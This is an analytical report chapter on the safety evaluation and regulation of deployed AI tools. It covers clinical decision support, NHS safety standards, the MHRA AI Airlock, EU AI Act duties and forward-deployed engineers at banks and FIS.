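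The more independent trial still supports the first study's findings on the process of care. Its physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis or treatment were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The first study's funding is therefore not enough to explain why it found fewer errors. But the trial has a similar weakness. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may sometimes have been grading the model's wording. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on the process results, while the trial's own summary says that the tool did not reduce treatment failure.

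### Better notes and better health

Fewer errors may not measurably improve patients' health. About 98 per cent of the trial's patients treated without the tool avoided treatment failure, and many minor infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his raised heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the trial might well have counted his treatment as a success.

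Patients' reports can mislead too. In the first study, 7.9 per cent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. If AI Consult stops clinicians from prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, some patients may therefore be less satisfied even though their care has improved.

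But the care itself may have changed less than the notes. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure, although these comparisons involved far fewer patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 US cents a patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of this possibility, in which health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria received advice from a language model. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the plans made with the model's help. Physicians working at the clinics, however, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The advice also led to more testing for anaemia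 and urinary infections, but laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the number of cases found. The tool and clinics differed from Penda's, but the result is a good reason for a deployer to have a second clinician examine some of the patients, not just read their notes.

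## Rules that give the maker and the user separate safety duties

Penda could decide for itself how much testing AI Consult needed, because Kenya's medical device regulator had placed the tool outside its scope. In England and the European Union, public authorities have written rules that divide this work between the developer and the deployer. The English rules date from 2009 and cover software that the National Health Service (NHS) uses in care. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

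### Two standards, two safety cases

England has two standards, DCB0129 for the developer, which it calls the manufacturer, and DCB0160 for the deployer. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions are from 2018, so they are older than any AI note-taker built on a large language model.

Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The safety officer, a registered clinician with some training in digital safety, oversees the work and signs it off. The hazard log is a running record of the ways the system could harm a patient. For each hazard, it lists the causes, a risk rating based on severity and likelihood, the controls that reduce the risk, and the people responsible for those controls.

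*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (2022) contrasts safety cases with a compliance-based approach. A safety case has to show that its authors understood the relevant risks and dealt with them, whereas under a compliance-based approach a product counts as safe if it meets certain technical standards.

The developer writes one safety case and can reuse it for every customer. Each customer writes its own, because DCB0160 covers the risks of that particular deployment, including those from updates and from switching the system off. Under the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the developer must present its findings to the customer. The customer must check that the developer has complied, and should not adopt the product if it has not. For some products, NHS England also reviews the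 developer's documents. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires those documents to be good enough for customers to make an informed risk assessment.

### One missing allergy in two hazard logs

An AI note-taker, or ambient scribe, records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to summarise it for the patient's record. Suppose a patient mentions that penicillin once made her face swell, and the summary leaves this out. Months later another doctor reads the record and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists "missing critical information" among the hazards of these products. The two parties might record this hazard as follows.

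| | Developer's log (DCB0129) | General practice's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | The software mishears the drug's name, or the model drops the allergy from the summary | The doctor approves the note without reading it, or nobody enters the allergy in the record's allergy field |
| Controls | An allergy heading in every note, with a link to the transcript | Doctors check the heading, and the prescribing software warns about recorded allergies |
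| Evidence | Omission rate in scripted consultations with various accents | Audit of approved notes against the recordings |
| Needed from the other party | A doctor's check of every note | The omission rate, and notice of every change to the model |

The bottom row contains the assumptions of use. If the practice records 30,000 consultations a year and patients mention a drug allergy in 2 per cent of them, that makes 600 consultations. If the software omits 3 per cent of these allergies, 18 notes a year will be missing an allergy. The developer may assume that doctors catch nine omissions in ten, leaving about two. If doctors at the end of a long clinic session catch only half, nine will remain.

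The developer can measure the omission rate fairly easily by scripting 1,000 consultations that each mention an allergy. At a rate of 3 per cent, it would find about 30 omissions. The practice has only ordinary consultations to check. Auditing a random 300 of them would be a lot of work for a small practice, and only about six would mention an allergy. At the same omission rate, the audit would have an 83 per cent chance (0.97⁶) of finding no omissions.

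The practice is much better placed than the developer to measure how well its doctors check the notes. It could give them mock consultations, leave allergies out of some of the notes and count how many omissions they notice. The developer could run a similar exercise elsewhere, but the result might not hold for these doctors and their workload.

Both parties may also count the same check. NHS England's template for a hazard log has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, a consultancy that teaches the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* that people interpret these terms in many ways. If the developer's rating already allows for the doctor's check, and the practice starts from that rating and also lists the check as a control, the recorded risk falls twice for the same check.

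### What NHS England tells buyers of note-takers

NHS England first published guidance on ambient voice products in April 2025, as HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported, and has since issued a second version. The guidance tells buyers to appoint a safety officer, write the DCB0160 documents, and ask the developer for its safety case and for evidence about errors and omissions, including tests by clinicians. Users must review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. After launch, buyers must audit notes and collect monitoring data independently of the developer.

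NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers and the evidence each has submitted. This saves buyers some work, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete and does not endorse the products.

A note-taker that summarises conversations with generative AI is probably a medical device, while one that only transcribes speech probably isn't, because the user can easily check the text. Under the guidance, buyers should assess this independently and not rely on the supplier's declaration.

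A user can also use the product for something other than its intended purpose. If a doctor asks the note-taker what the consultation missed, the model may suggest a diagnosis, although the developer never validated it for diagnosis. The developer has to build in safeguards and state the intended use, and the deployer has to train its staff, but neither can list every instruction a user might type.

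Deployers may run pilots for up to four months, but the supplier must still follow the rules during a pilot. In the example above, four months would include about 200 mentions of an allergy and six omissions. The practice would learn of the omissions only if somebody compared the notes with the recordings.

NHS organisations may still be liable if a patient comes to harm, much as a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. NHS England advises them to agree responsibilities with the supplier in a contract. Its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that example hazard logs and safety cases will appear during 2026 and 2027, so organisations that adopted early had to write their own.

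### Testing the rules in the AI Airlock

Medical devices also come under the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the regulator and developers try out existing rules on real products. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

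One pilot product suggests treatments, investigations and referrals. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, the product's language model draws on verified medical sources and gives no answer if they contain too little information. The MHRA wanted to know whether this design had regulatory advantages. The developer can specify when the product should give no answer, and a tester can check this by removing the relevant guideline and seeing whether the product still answers. However, a model can also misread a guideline that it has found.

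OncoFlow, another pilot candidate, makes software that supports decisions about cancer treatment by analysing clinical notes and guidelines. Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that the company tested the software in simulated clinical settings and refined the tools that explain its output. Explanations are a particular difficulty with opaque models, because a language model can give a plausible reason for a recommendation even if something else in the input determined it. A doctor who finds the reason convincing has therefore not necessarily checked the recommendation.

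The MHRA's three pilot workshops covered explainability, hallucinations (fluent but false output) and monitoring after sale. Health Tech World's *MHRA expands AI Airlock programme with a £3.6 million funding boost* says the pilot underlined the need to watch for changes in performance and for users who rely on a product too much. Developers can look for performance changes if customers send them the data, but deployers have to look for over-reliance themselves because it happens in the clinic.

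Seven products, including a clinical note-taker (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026), took part in the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026. Schedules were slightly longer than in the pilot, to allow closer work with the regulator (MHRA, *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI*, 2025). NHS England took part as a developer, and one of its teams used a language-model tool to explore how developers could improve AI devices quickly without endangering patients (Templeman-Coleman, *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, 2026).

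MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* says that existing frameworks were designed for traditional medical technologies and not for the issues AI raises. One difficulty is that device rules suit a product that stays the same. The second phase therefore examined predetermined change control plans, in which a developer describes in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them. If the regulator accepts the plan, it does not have to assess each change separately. This works best for changes with predictable effects, such as retraining on more recent records, but a developer that rents its language model may not know how the next version will differ.

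The Airlock is better evidence about the rules than about the products. The MHRA helped to frame the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the candidates carried out all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The MHRA also calls the tests a snapshot of longer validation work, and none of the reports is formal guidance.

### The EU AI Act

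The AI Act calls the developer the provider. Most duties of providers and deployers concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The second is AI in products that already come under EU safety law and need assessment by an outside body, including many medical devices. A note-taker that its maker may certify without an outside body would not belong to the second group.

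Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the input data the system needs and its performance for particular groups of people. They must explain how humans should oversee the system, how to interpret its output and which changes the provider has planned. Such a document would have helped Epic's early customers. The article does not expressly require a provider to give its definition of sepsis, but Epic could hardly have explained its accuracy figure without one.

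Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must use the instructions to monitor the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

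Article 26 imposes a lighter duty on the deployer than DCB0160 does, since it does not require a safety case. But it also makes the deployer more dependent on the provider. If the instructions for a note-taker did not mention that it can omit allergies, a deployer could follow them and never check for missing allergies. Under DCB0160, an English practice has to draw up its own list of hazards, so it has at least a chance of noticing the problem.

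Article 72 gives the provider a corresponding duty to monitor its product after sale. The provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life, and deployers may supply some of that data. For example, a hospital's logs might record a shift in the timing of its blood tests, and a provider that received those logs could recognise how the shift would affect the model.

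Many providers buy parts of their systems from other firms. Article 25 requires a provider and its supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, so that the provider can comply. This agreement resembles the development interface agreement in the car industry. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The article also protects trade secrets, so the dispute that Swedish car makers had with their suppliers could still arise.

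Under the same article, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose to a high-risk one. For example, a hospital that used a general chatbot to triage emergency patients would take on all the duties of a provider. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give the hospital information and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in its usage policy might be enough, and the hospital would then have a provider's duties without a right to the developer's help.

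If Penda operated in the EU, it would probably count as the provider of AI Consult as well as its deployer, because it built the tool and put it into service. OpenAI would be Penda's supplier.

Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems under real-world conditions before they sell them. As adopted in 2024, it covered the uses in Annex III. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority for approval, obtain the informed consent of the people involved, and make sure somebody can reverse or disregard the system's output. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. If the provider works with a deployer, they must sign an agreement on their roles, and the provider must tell the deployer everything relevant to the deployer's decision to take part. These terms would suit a trial in shadow mode, because nobody acts on the system's output and there is no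 action to reverse.

The EU postponed most of these duties shortly before they were due to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 13, 25 and 26 therefore do not bind anyone yet. Articles 60 and 72 are in other chapters and fall under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but they depend on a definition of high-risk systems that was also postponed, so they probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

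Since 2 August 2025, a developer that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to give documentation of its capabilities and limitations to firms that build on it.

### Do separate duties work?

Critics of split duties argue that each party can rely on the other for safety. The developer can rely on the doctor who approves the note, while the practice relies on the developer's safety case. Critics also argue that a small deployer cannot do the checks the rules assign to it, such as the audit of 300 consultations.

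There is some evidence on compliance from England, but none yet from the EU. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The 178 that reported how many digital products they used had 14,747 in total, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among the deployments with enough data, only 17 per cent had safety case reports from both the developer and the deployer, and about 70 per cent had neither.

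Some organisations' comments came close to admitting what the critics allege. One said it did not ask for the DCB0129 report when buying, because "suppliers should provide this by default", and that it kept no record of whether they had. Others reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when an upgrade was due.

Some organisations had no central register to search, so a missing report does not prove that nobody assessed the system, let alone that it is dangerous. Many of the systems are also old, and the survey did not count AI products separately. Oskrochi is head of safety at the company Curistica and has written about his commercial work in this field, so he has an interest in the subject. But the survey may also make the organisations look better than they are. Some counted only a handful of systems because they defined health IT narrowly. The researchers did not assess the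 quality of the reports, though they mention safety cases that were lightly edited templates or copies of another organisation's.

Even large deployers provide evidence for the second criticism, which concerns small ones. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (August 2026) summarised a follow-up analysis of NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The analysis found that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The earlier survey had counted an average of 107 deployed products per trust, so one full-time officer would be responsible for roughly 80. Even that estimate is optimistic, because most officers have other jobs. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) described the work as "a small part of multiple peoples' roles". Neither study covered general practices, which are usually much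 smaller and are obvious customers for note-takers.

Defenders of separate duties reply that without them the deployer would have no right to the developer's knowledge. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that any health organisation looking to adopt a product can request the developer's DCB0129 documents and should receive them. If only the developer had a duty, the assessment would leave out the practice's doctors and workload, while a deployer with sole responsibility would have to guess the omission rate.

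The reply is sound in principle, but in England the information often hasn't reached the deployer. About three quarters of the deployments in the survey had no developer's report on file. Central London Community Healthcare, an NHS trust, had both its own report and the manufacturer's for 32 systems, but for another 16 it had to write its own without the manufacturer's analysis. *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals* (2023) quotes trusts that could not say how their sepsis alerts worked because the algorithm belonged to the supplier. A safety case need not disclose the algorithm, and a hospital can manage without it if it knows the error rates and the conditions under which they were measured.

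Weak enforcement explains at least part of this. Nobody monitors compliance centrally. NHS England says organisations must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. Parliament has since created stronger powers. A duty to comply with such standards came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has allowed it to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards, but the current versions keep the weaker duty. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider or deployer that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

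Thirteen organisations in the survey reported having both documents for every product they used, and one of them used 50 products. If that organisation's answers were accurate, full compliance is possible for an organisation of moderate size. Nobody has compared patient harm between organisations that comply and those that don't, so it is unclear how much the documents improve safety.

NHS England held a public consultation, which closed in September 2026, on revising both standards. It asked whether requirements should vary with a product's risk, whether the guidance should cover AI, and who should be accountable for risks that pass from one system to another. It also asked how to help small organisations with limited resources.

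Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central database of developers' reports and a way for trusts to share their own assessments. One well-funded laboratory could measure how often each note-taking product omits an allergy, testing with many accents and after every update, and publish the results for all buyers. A practice would then no longer have to run the test it is least able to do, but it would still have to find out whether its own doctors read the notes before approving them.

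## Engineers placed inside customers by AI laboratories

Under the English and European rules, the developer and the deployer learn about each other mostly by exchanging documents. Forward-deployed engineers, whom the developer sends to build and adapt the system inside the customer's organisation, learn more directly and help decide what the system must and must not do. An engineer who sits beside a bank investigator for a month will see habits that the investigator would never have thought to write down. But the developer also earns more when the customer uses its model more, and when the companies describe this work, they write much more about speed and adoption than about safety.

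### From IBM and Palantir to the laboratories

IBM's customer engineers installed and repaired the machines that it rented to businesses, usually on the customer's premises. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for governments, armies and large firms, created the modern role of forward deployed engineer about twenty years ago. In *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, Orosz (2025) describes a software engineer who alternates between customers' teams and the company's product teams, and who does a mix of software, sales and platform engineering. Palantir called these engineers "Deltas", and until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers. According to Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*, the Deltas sold and developed Palantir's products, and the company turned some of the features they identified into software for all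 its customers.

OpenAI's team grew from 2 engineers to 52 during 2025, according to ZenML's *Forward Deployed Engineering for Enterprise LLM Deployments* (2025), which summarises an interview with the team's leader, Colin Jarvis. In May 2026 the company set up the majority-owned OpenAI Deployment Company. OpenAI (2026) says the new firm has 19 partners, more than $4 billion of initial investment and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consultancy it agreed to buy. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) puts the total after that deal at "hundreds" of engineers.

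Anthropic announced a joint venture with three investment firms in May 2026. The venture, now called Ode, has $1.5 billion in funding. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the venture will serve mid-sized customers such as community banks and regional health systems. Anthropic is also spending $100 million on an academy that trains engineers employed by other firms, and wants to train more than 10,000 by the end of 2027. According to ITPro's *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers*, trainees work through a simulated deployment, from choosing a use to security review and handover, and take a graded practical test. Those who pass then lead a real project at their own organisation for 12 weeks.

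The cloud companies have similar units. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has committed $1 billion to its unit, which Amazon says will embed thousands of engineers with customers. According to Quartz (2026), each customer will get five or six engineers, in cycles of roughly 45 days. Microsoft and Google have also announced investments or expansions.

Counts of job advertisements show how quickly demand has grown.

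| Count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcast, US advertisements | About 1,200 in 2025 | 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Indeed, postings | 643 in April 2025 | 5,330 in April 2026 |
| LinkUp, active listings | Roughly 300 through 2022 and 2023 | More than 5,000 by early 2026 |

The Lightcast figures come from TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*, the Indeed figures from Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), and the last row from LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*. Only the growth within each row is informative, because the sources measure different things; LinkUp, for example, includes any listing that mentions the role in its description. The figures also cover job advertisements, not engineers employed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many such engineers they have, but the business magazine Barron's, in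 an analysis carried by Mint, used LinkedIn data and recent acquisitions to estimate that they had about 800 between them in mid-November 2026.

Deloitte, Accenture and KPMG, all consultancies, were three of the four companies that advertised the most jobs in Lightcast's data. Many embedded engineers therefore don't work for the model's developer and may have no direct contact with the people who train the model.

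Most deployers are also too small to get a team from a laboratory. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) gives the median advertised salary for these engineers as more than $188,000. At that rate, six engineers for 45 days cost about $140,000 in salaries. OpenAI's original team looked for problems worth at least tens of millions of dollars to the customer, which rules out an English general practice that uses an AI note-taker.

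### Writing down what the experts do

OpenAI says a typical engagement starts with a study of where AI could create the most value, followed by the choice of a few workflows. The engineers then design, build and test systems inside the customer's organisation, connecting the models to its data, tools and controls. OpenAI describes this work in commercial terms, but much of it is relevant to safety, as two of the projects in ZenML's summary show.

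The first was at a European chip maker, where OpenAI's engineers worked on site to learn how the company designed and checked its chips. The customer's engineers spent 70 to 80 per cent of their time fixing bugs and maintaining compatibility. When a test failed, an experienced engineer would look through logs and system states, typically in a sequence of about 20 actions. OpenAI's team worked with these experts to record such sequences as labelled examples. It also added telemetry to the agent, a modified version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, to evaluate each step the agent took.

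An eval built this way can show where an agent goes wrong, which the product teams interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues often could not find out. If the agent gets each of the 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole sequence correctly only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). A score for the final diagnosis would show that the agent usually fails, but the step-by-step record also shows which steps to repair. The experts still have to say which steps are essential, so that an agent isn't marked down for finding the fault by another route.

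The team extended the agent's permissions in stages, which let the customer watch the agent's mistakes at one level before granting the next. At first the agent could only investigate a bug and open a ticket with its preliminary analysis, which a human engineer then took over. Once the customer's staff trusted these tickets, the agent could attempt repairs and submit them as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person can review before they enter the main code. The team then found that the agent needed a place to run and test its own code.

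At an Asian car company, the engineers divided the work differently. Staff had to phone colleagues in manufacturing, logistics and procurement whenever a supply problem arose. OpenAI's team built a system in which a language model combines data from these departments, simulates the alternatives and recommends one. Ordinary code enforces the most important rules, such as a minimum number of suppliers for each critical component.

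Suppose every critical part must have at least two suppliers. A planner might have followed that rule for years without seeing it in writing. Once an engineer has noticed the rule and turned it into code, the software can reject every plan that breaks it, whatever the model recommends. A tester can check that code in the same way as a payroll program. This is one of the few ways to avoid the difficulty of specifying a learned component, because the component no longer makes the decision. It works only for rules that somebody can state exactly, and nobody could write such a rule for whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is believable.

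Jarvis likes to try a task about ten times before building anything, and he considers a working product plausible if seven or eight attempts succeed. This is a sensible way to decide whether to start, but it gives very little information about reliability. With eight successes in ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Pilots therefore need far more cases, and pilots of customer-service agents also need repeated trials of the same case.

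The last step is to take failures back to the developer. If the system retrieves the wrong document, an engineer on site can usually repair the search. If the model doesn't follow an instruction in the right document, the engineer can reword the prompt, but only the developer can retrain the model. OpenAI says the Deployment Company will keep customers closely connected to its research and product teams, a connection that an independent consultant could not easily offer.

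### Morgan Stanley's questions

The American bank Morgan Stanley was an early customer for this kind of work. According to The Decoder, it signed an agreement with OpenAI in the summer of 2022, several months before ChatGPT launched. It wanted an assistant to answer its financial advisers' questions from internal procedures and research reports. Its existing chatbots relied on 10,000 prepared questions and answers, which had taken several years to compile and covered only 10 to 20 per cent of what people asked.

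In the interview *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025), Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's generative AI team, explained how the team tested the new assistant. Scale AI, which published the interview, helps companies evaluate their AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in promoting evals. The team began by asking the assistant questions such as how to open an account for a client. The answers looked good, but nobody on the team was a financial adviser, so they could not tell whether a step was missing or whether the missing step was critical.

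They therefore set up a test environment in which advisers and their support staff asked questions and rated the answers. The team classed the bad answers as inaccurate, incomplete or made up. It then had the assistant cite its source and asked the experts whether that source was the right one. This showed whether the search had found the wrong document or the model had misreported the right one. Many of the early faults were in the search.

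An early comparison helped convince the bank's leaders and its control staff. The assistant and a human expert each had an hour to answer the same 25 questions. Only the assistant finished, and Elliott said its answers were much better. However, the limit of 2.4 minutes a question favoured software, and Elliott did not say how many answers were correct or who judged them. Even a perfect score would have ruled out only error rates above about 11 per cent.

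The team also tried scoring a thousand questions automatically with cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are after software has converted them into lists of numbers. Elliott said they learned "literally" nothing from the scores. One likely reason is that a procedure for opening an account reads almost the same with and without the step in which the client signs.

The bank settled on 500 questions as a regression suite, a fixed test that the team repeated after every change, such as a new search rule, to check that it hadn't broken something that used to work. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* adds that advisers and prompt engineers graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence. The bank's staff took the results to OpenAI and asked how to change the retrieval methods to reach the accuracy they needed. For a later tool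 that summarises meetings, the bank built test sets from different types of meeting and checked whether the model caught the important action items without introducing errors.

After the launch, annotators also began grading the answers to a sample of real questions, perhaps a hundred a day. For each answer they record whether it was accurate and complete, whether it drew on the right article, and whether a better article existed. If the assistant starts citing old articles, for example, the team knows to check the rule that filters by date.

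The fixed suite and the daily sample make up for each other's weaknesses. Running the same 500 questions before and after a change shows the team which answers got worse, but over time the team may tune the search to those questions and neglect others. The daily sample brings in questions that nobody foresaw, but it is small. If one answer in 1,000 had a serious error, a daily sample of 100 would catch one only about every ten days. The bank also uses AI graders, which Elliott said can cover 5,000 answers instead of a hundred. She said their results were comparable to the human grades but gave no figures.

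Accounts differ on how long testing took. ZenML says that the team had the basic system working in six to eight weeks, then needed four more months of piloting and evals before advisers trusted it, though a later passage gives six months. Elliott says the pilot lasted nine months. Fortune (2023) reported in March that 300 advisers were testing the tool ahead of a release to all 16,000. By any of these figures, testing took at least twice as long as building, and by Elliott's it took five or six times as long.

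Elliott said the bank would feel comfortable releasing an internal tool that gave good answers 80 per cent of the time if its users could judge them, since people don't answer perfectly either. She said a tool for clients would have to be right much more consistently. If each of the 16,000 advisers asked one question a day, an 80 per cent success rate would still mean 3,200 poor answers a day, which the advisers are supposed to notice. But an adviser who asks how to open an unusual kind of account, like Elliott's team at the beginning, may not recognise that a step is missing.

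The published results mostly measure use. OpenAI reports that 98 per cent of adviser teams use the assistant, while OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise* makes the stronger claim that 98 per cent of advisers use OpenAI every day. Both say that "access to documents" rose from 20 to 80 per cent, but neither defines the term. Jarvis also reported that advisers' use of research reports tripled. None of these figures measures how many answers were wrong or how often an adviser acted on a wrong one. The bank's graders must have collected a great deal of evidence on how many answers were wrong, but the published accounts do not include it.

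### An agent for money-laundering investigations

FIS supplies banks with software that records their accounts and payments. On 4 May 2026 it announced that Anthropic's engineers were working inside FIS to design an agent for investigating financial crime. Two North American banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank, were to be among the first users, and FIS planned to offer the agent more widely in the second half of the year.

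Banks have to look for signs that customers are laundering money. When software flags an account, an investigator gathers evidence from several systems and decides whether to close the case or send the authorities a suspicious activity report. FIS (2026) says that investigators spend most of their time gathering evidence. The agent is meant to gather it automatically as soon as a case opens, compare the activity with known patterns of laundering, and flag the highest-risk cases for the investigator.

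The announcement begins to specify how the agent must work. Every conclusion must link to its source data, investigators must make every decision, and the platform must record what the agent does so that auditors can trace it. Customers' data must stay on infrastructure that FIS controls. Anthropic's engineers are also supposed to set up evaluation methods and teach FIS's staff to build more agents on their own.

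The links to source data should make it easy to check what the agent has put in the file, but they help much less in finding what it left out. If it overlooks an account in a relative's name, every statement in the file can still be correct and properly linked, and the investigator may close the case. Doctors have the same difficulty noticing a missing allergy when they check an AI note-taker's summary.

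FIS names three measures for evaluating the agent: cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work, and the time needed to review a case. It also promises fewer false positives and better-written reports, but its list doesn't include these or the number of laundering cases the agent causes a bank to miss. The target for speed is imprecise, since FIS promises in one passage to cut investigations from hours to minutes and in another from days to minutes.

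An agent could do well on all three measures and still do harm. Suppose a bank has 1,000 flagged cases, of which 50 involve laundering, and its investigators spend two hours on each. The agent rates 200 cases as high risk, including 45 of the 50. The investigators now spend an hour on each of these and five minutes on each of the other 800, so their total time falls from 2,000 hours to about 267. A person still decides every case, but five laundering cases get only five minutes each because the agent rated them low.

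To discover this, the bank could have investigators examine some of the low-rated cases in full. If they picked 100 of the 800 at random, they would have about an even chance of finding none of the five. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would need to examine about 360, which would use up much of the time saved. A quicker method is to give the agent old cases in which the bank already knows the outcome and count how many it rates too low. FIS and its banks may well do this, but the announcement does not mention it and contains no test results.

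The project also involves one more party than Morgan Stanley's. Anthropic's engineers work inside FIS, but most of the investigators who will use the agent work for FIS's customers, the banks. FIS is therefore a deployer in relation to Anthropic and a developer in relation to the banks. Its compliance staff know the regulations and the data, but they may not know how an investigator at Amalgamated Bank decides that an explanation is good enough. The engineers would have to learn that from the two banks during development, and investigators at later customers may judge explanations differently.

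### Who supplied the evidence

Journalists and labour-market firms have given independent evidence that the practice is growing. The evidence that it works comes from the companies concerned.

| Project | Reported result | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 98% adoption | Customer and developer |
| European chip maker | 20–30% more efficient where introduced, with a target of 50% | Developer |
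| BBVA, credit-risk analysis | Accuracy up from under 60% to 80% | Customer |
| FIS | None in the announcement | Customer and developer |

The Spanish bank BBVA offers the closest thing to a comparison of work with and without such an engineer. Zhao Ying, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes that the bank's team worked on its tool alone for months before an OpenAI engineer joined. The engineer proposed a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others, and accuracy rose to 80 per cent. If "accuracy" meant the same thing both times, the error rate fell by at least half.

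The engineer may well have caused that improvement, but the bank's team might have achieved some of it anyway with more time or a newer model. The report does not list which errors remained, and in credit-risk work some errors cost far more than others. BBVA is a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company, so its praise is not impartial.

None of these accounts compares the safety of similar systems built with and without embedded engineers. A laboratory whose customers request more engineers than it has could arrange this comparison fairly cheaply. It would randomly choose which customers get engineers first, give the others the same model and written guidance, and have graders who don't know which customers had engineers count harmful errors after six months. Until a laboratory does this, the case for embedding rests on the plausible argument that people specify a system better after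 watching the work it is meant to do.

### Selling and testing at the same time

One objection to embedding engineers is that they serve the developer's sales as well as the customer's safety. Emma Rowand, an analyst at Activant Capital, told Barron's that the laboratories are building "land-grab vehicles, and the land is operational dependency". An engineer who finds that an agent handles nine cases in ten well can recommend that people handle the tenth or that the agent handle them all. The second recommendation usually brings the developer more revenue.

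Jarvis answers that OpenAI treats its engineers as an investment in future products and doesn't depend on fees for their time, so they can turn down lucrative projects that don't fit. This removes the temptation to prolong a project, but not the temptation to sell more of the model. A stronger reply is that an embarrassing failure would hurt the developer more than an extra approval step would. That is probably true of failures people notice, such as a chatbot insulting a client, but a money-laundering case that an agent rated too low may never come to light.

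Investors can also have a conflict of interest. According to OpenAI, the Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. These businesses are natural customers, so an investment firm could own part of both the deployer and the company that sells to it. The deployer's managers might then find it awkward to reject a system their owner has backed.

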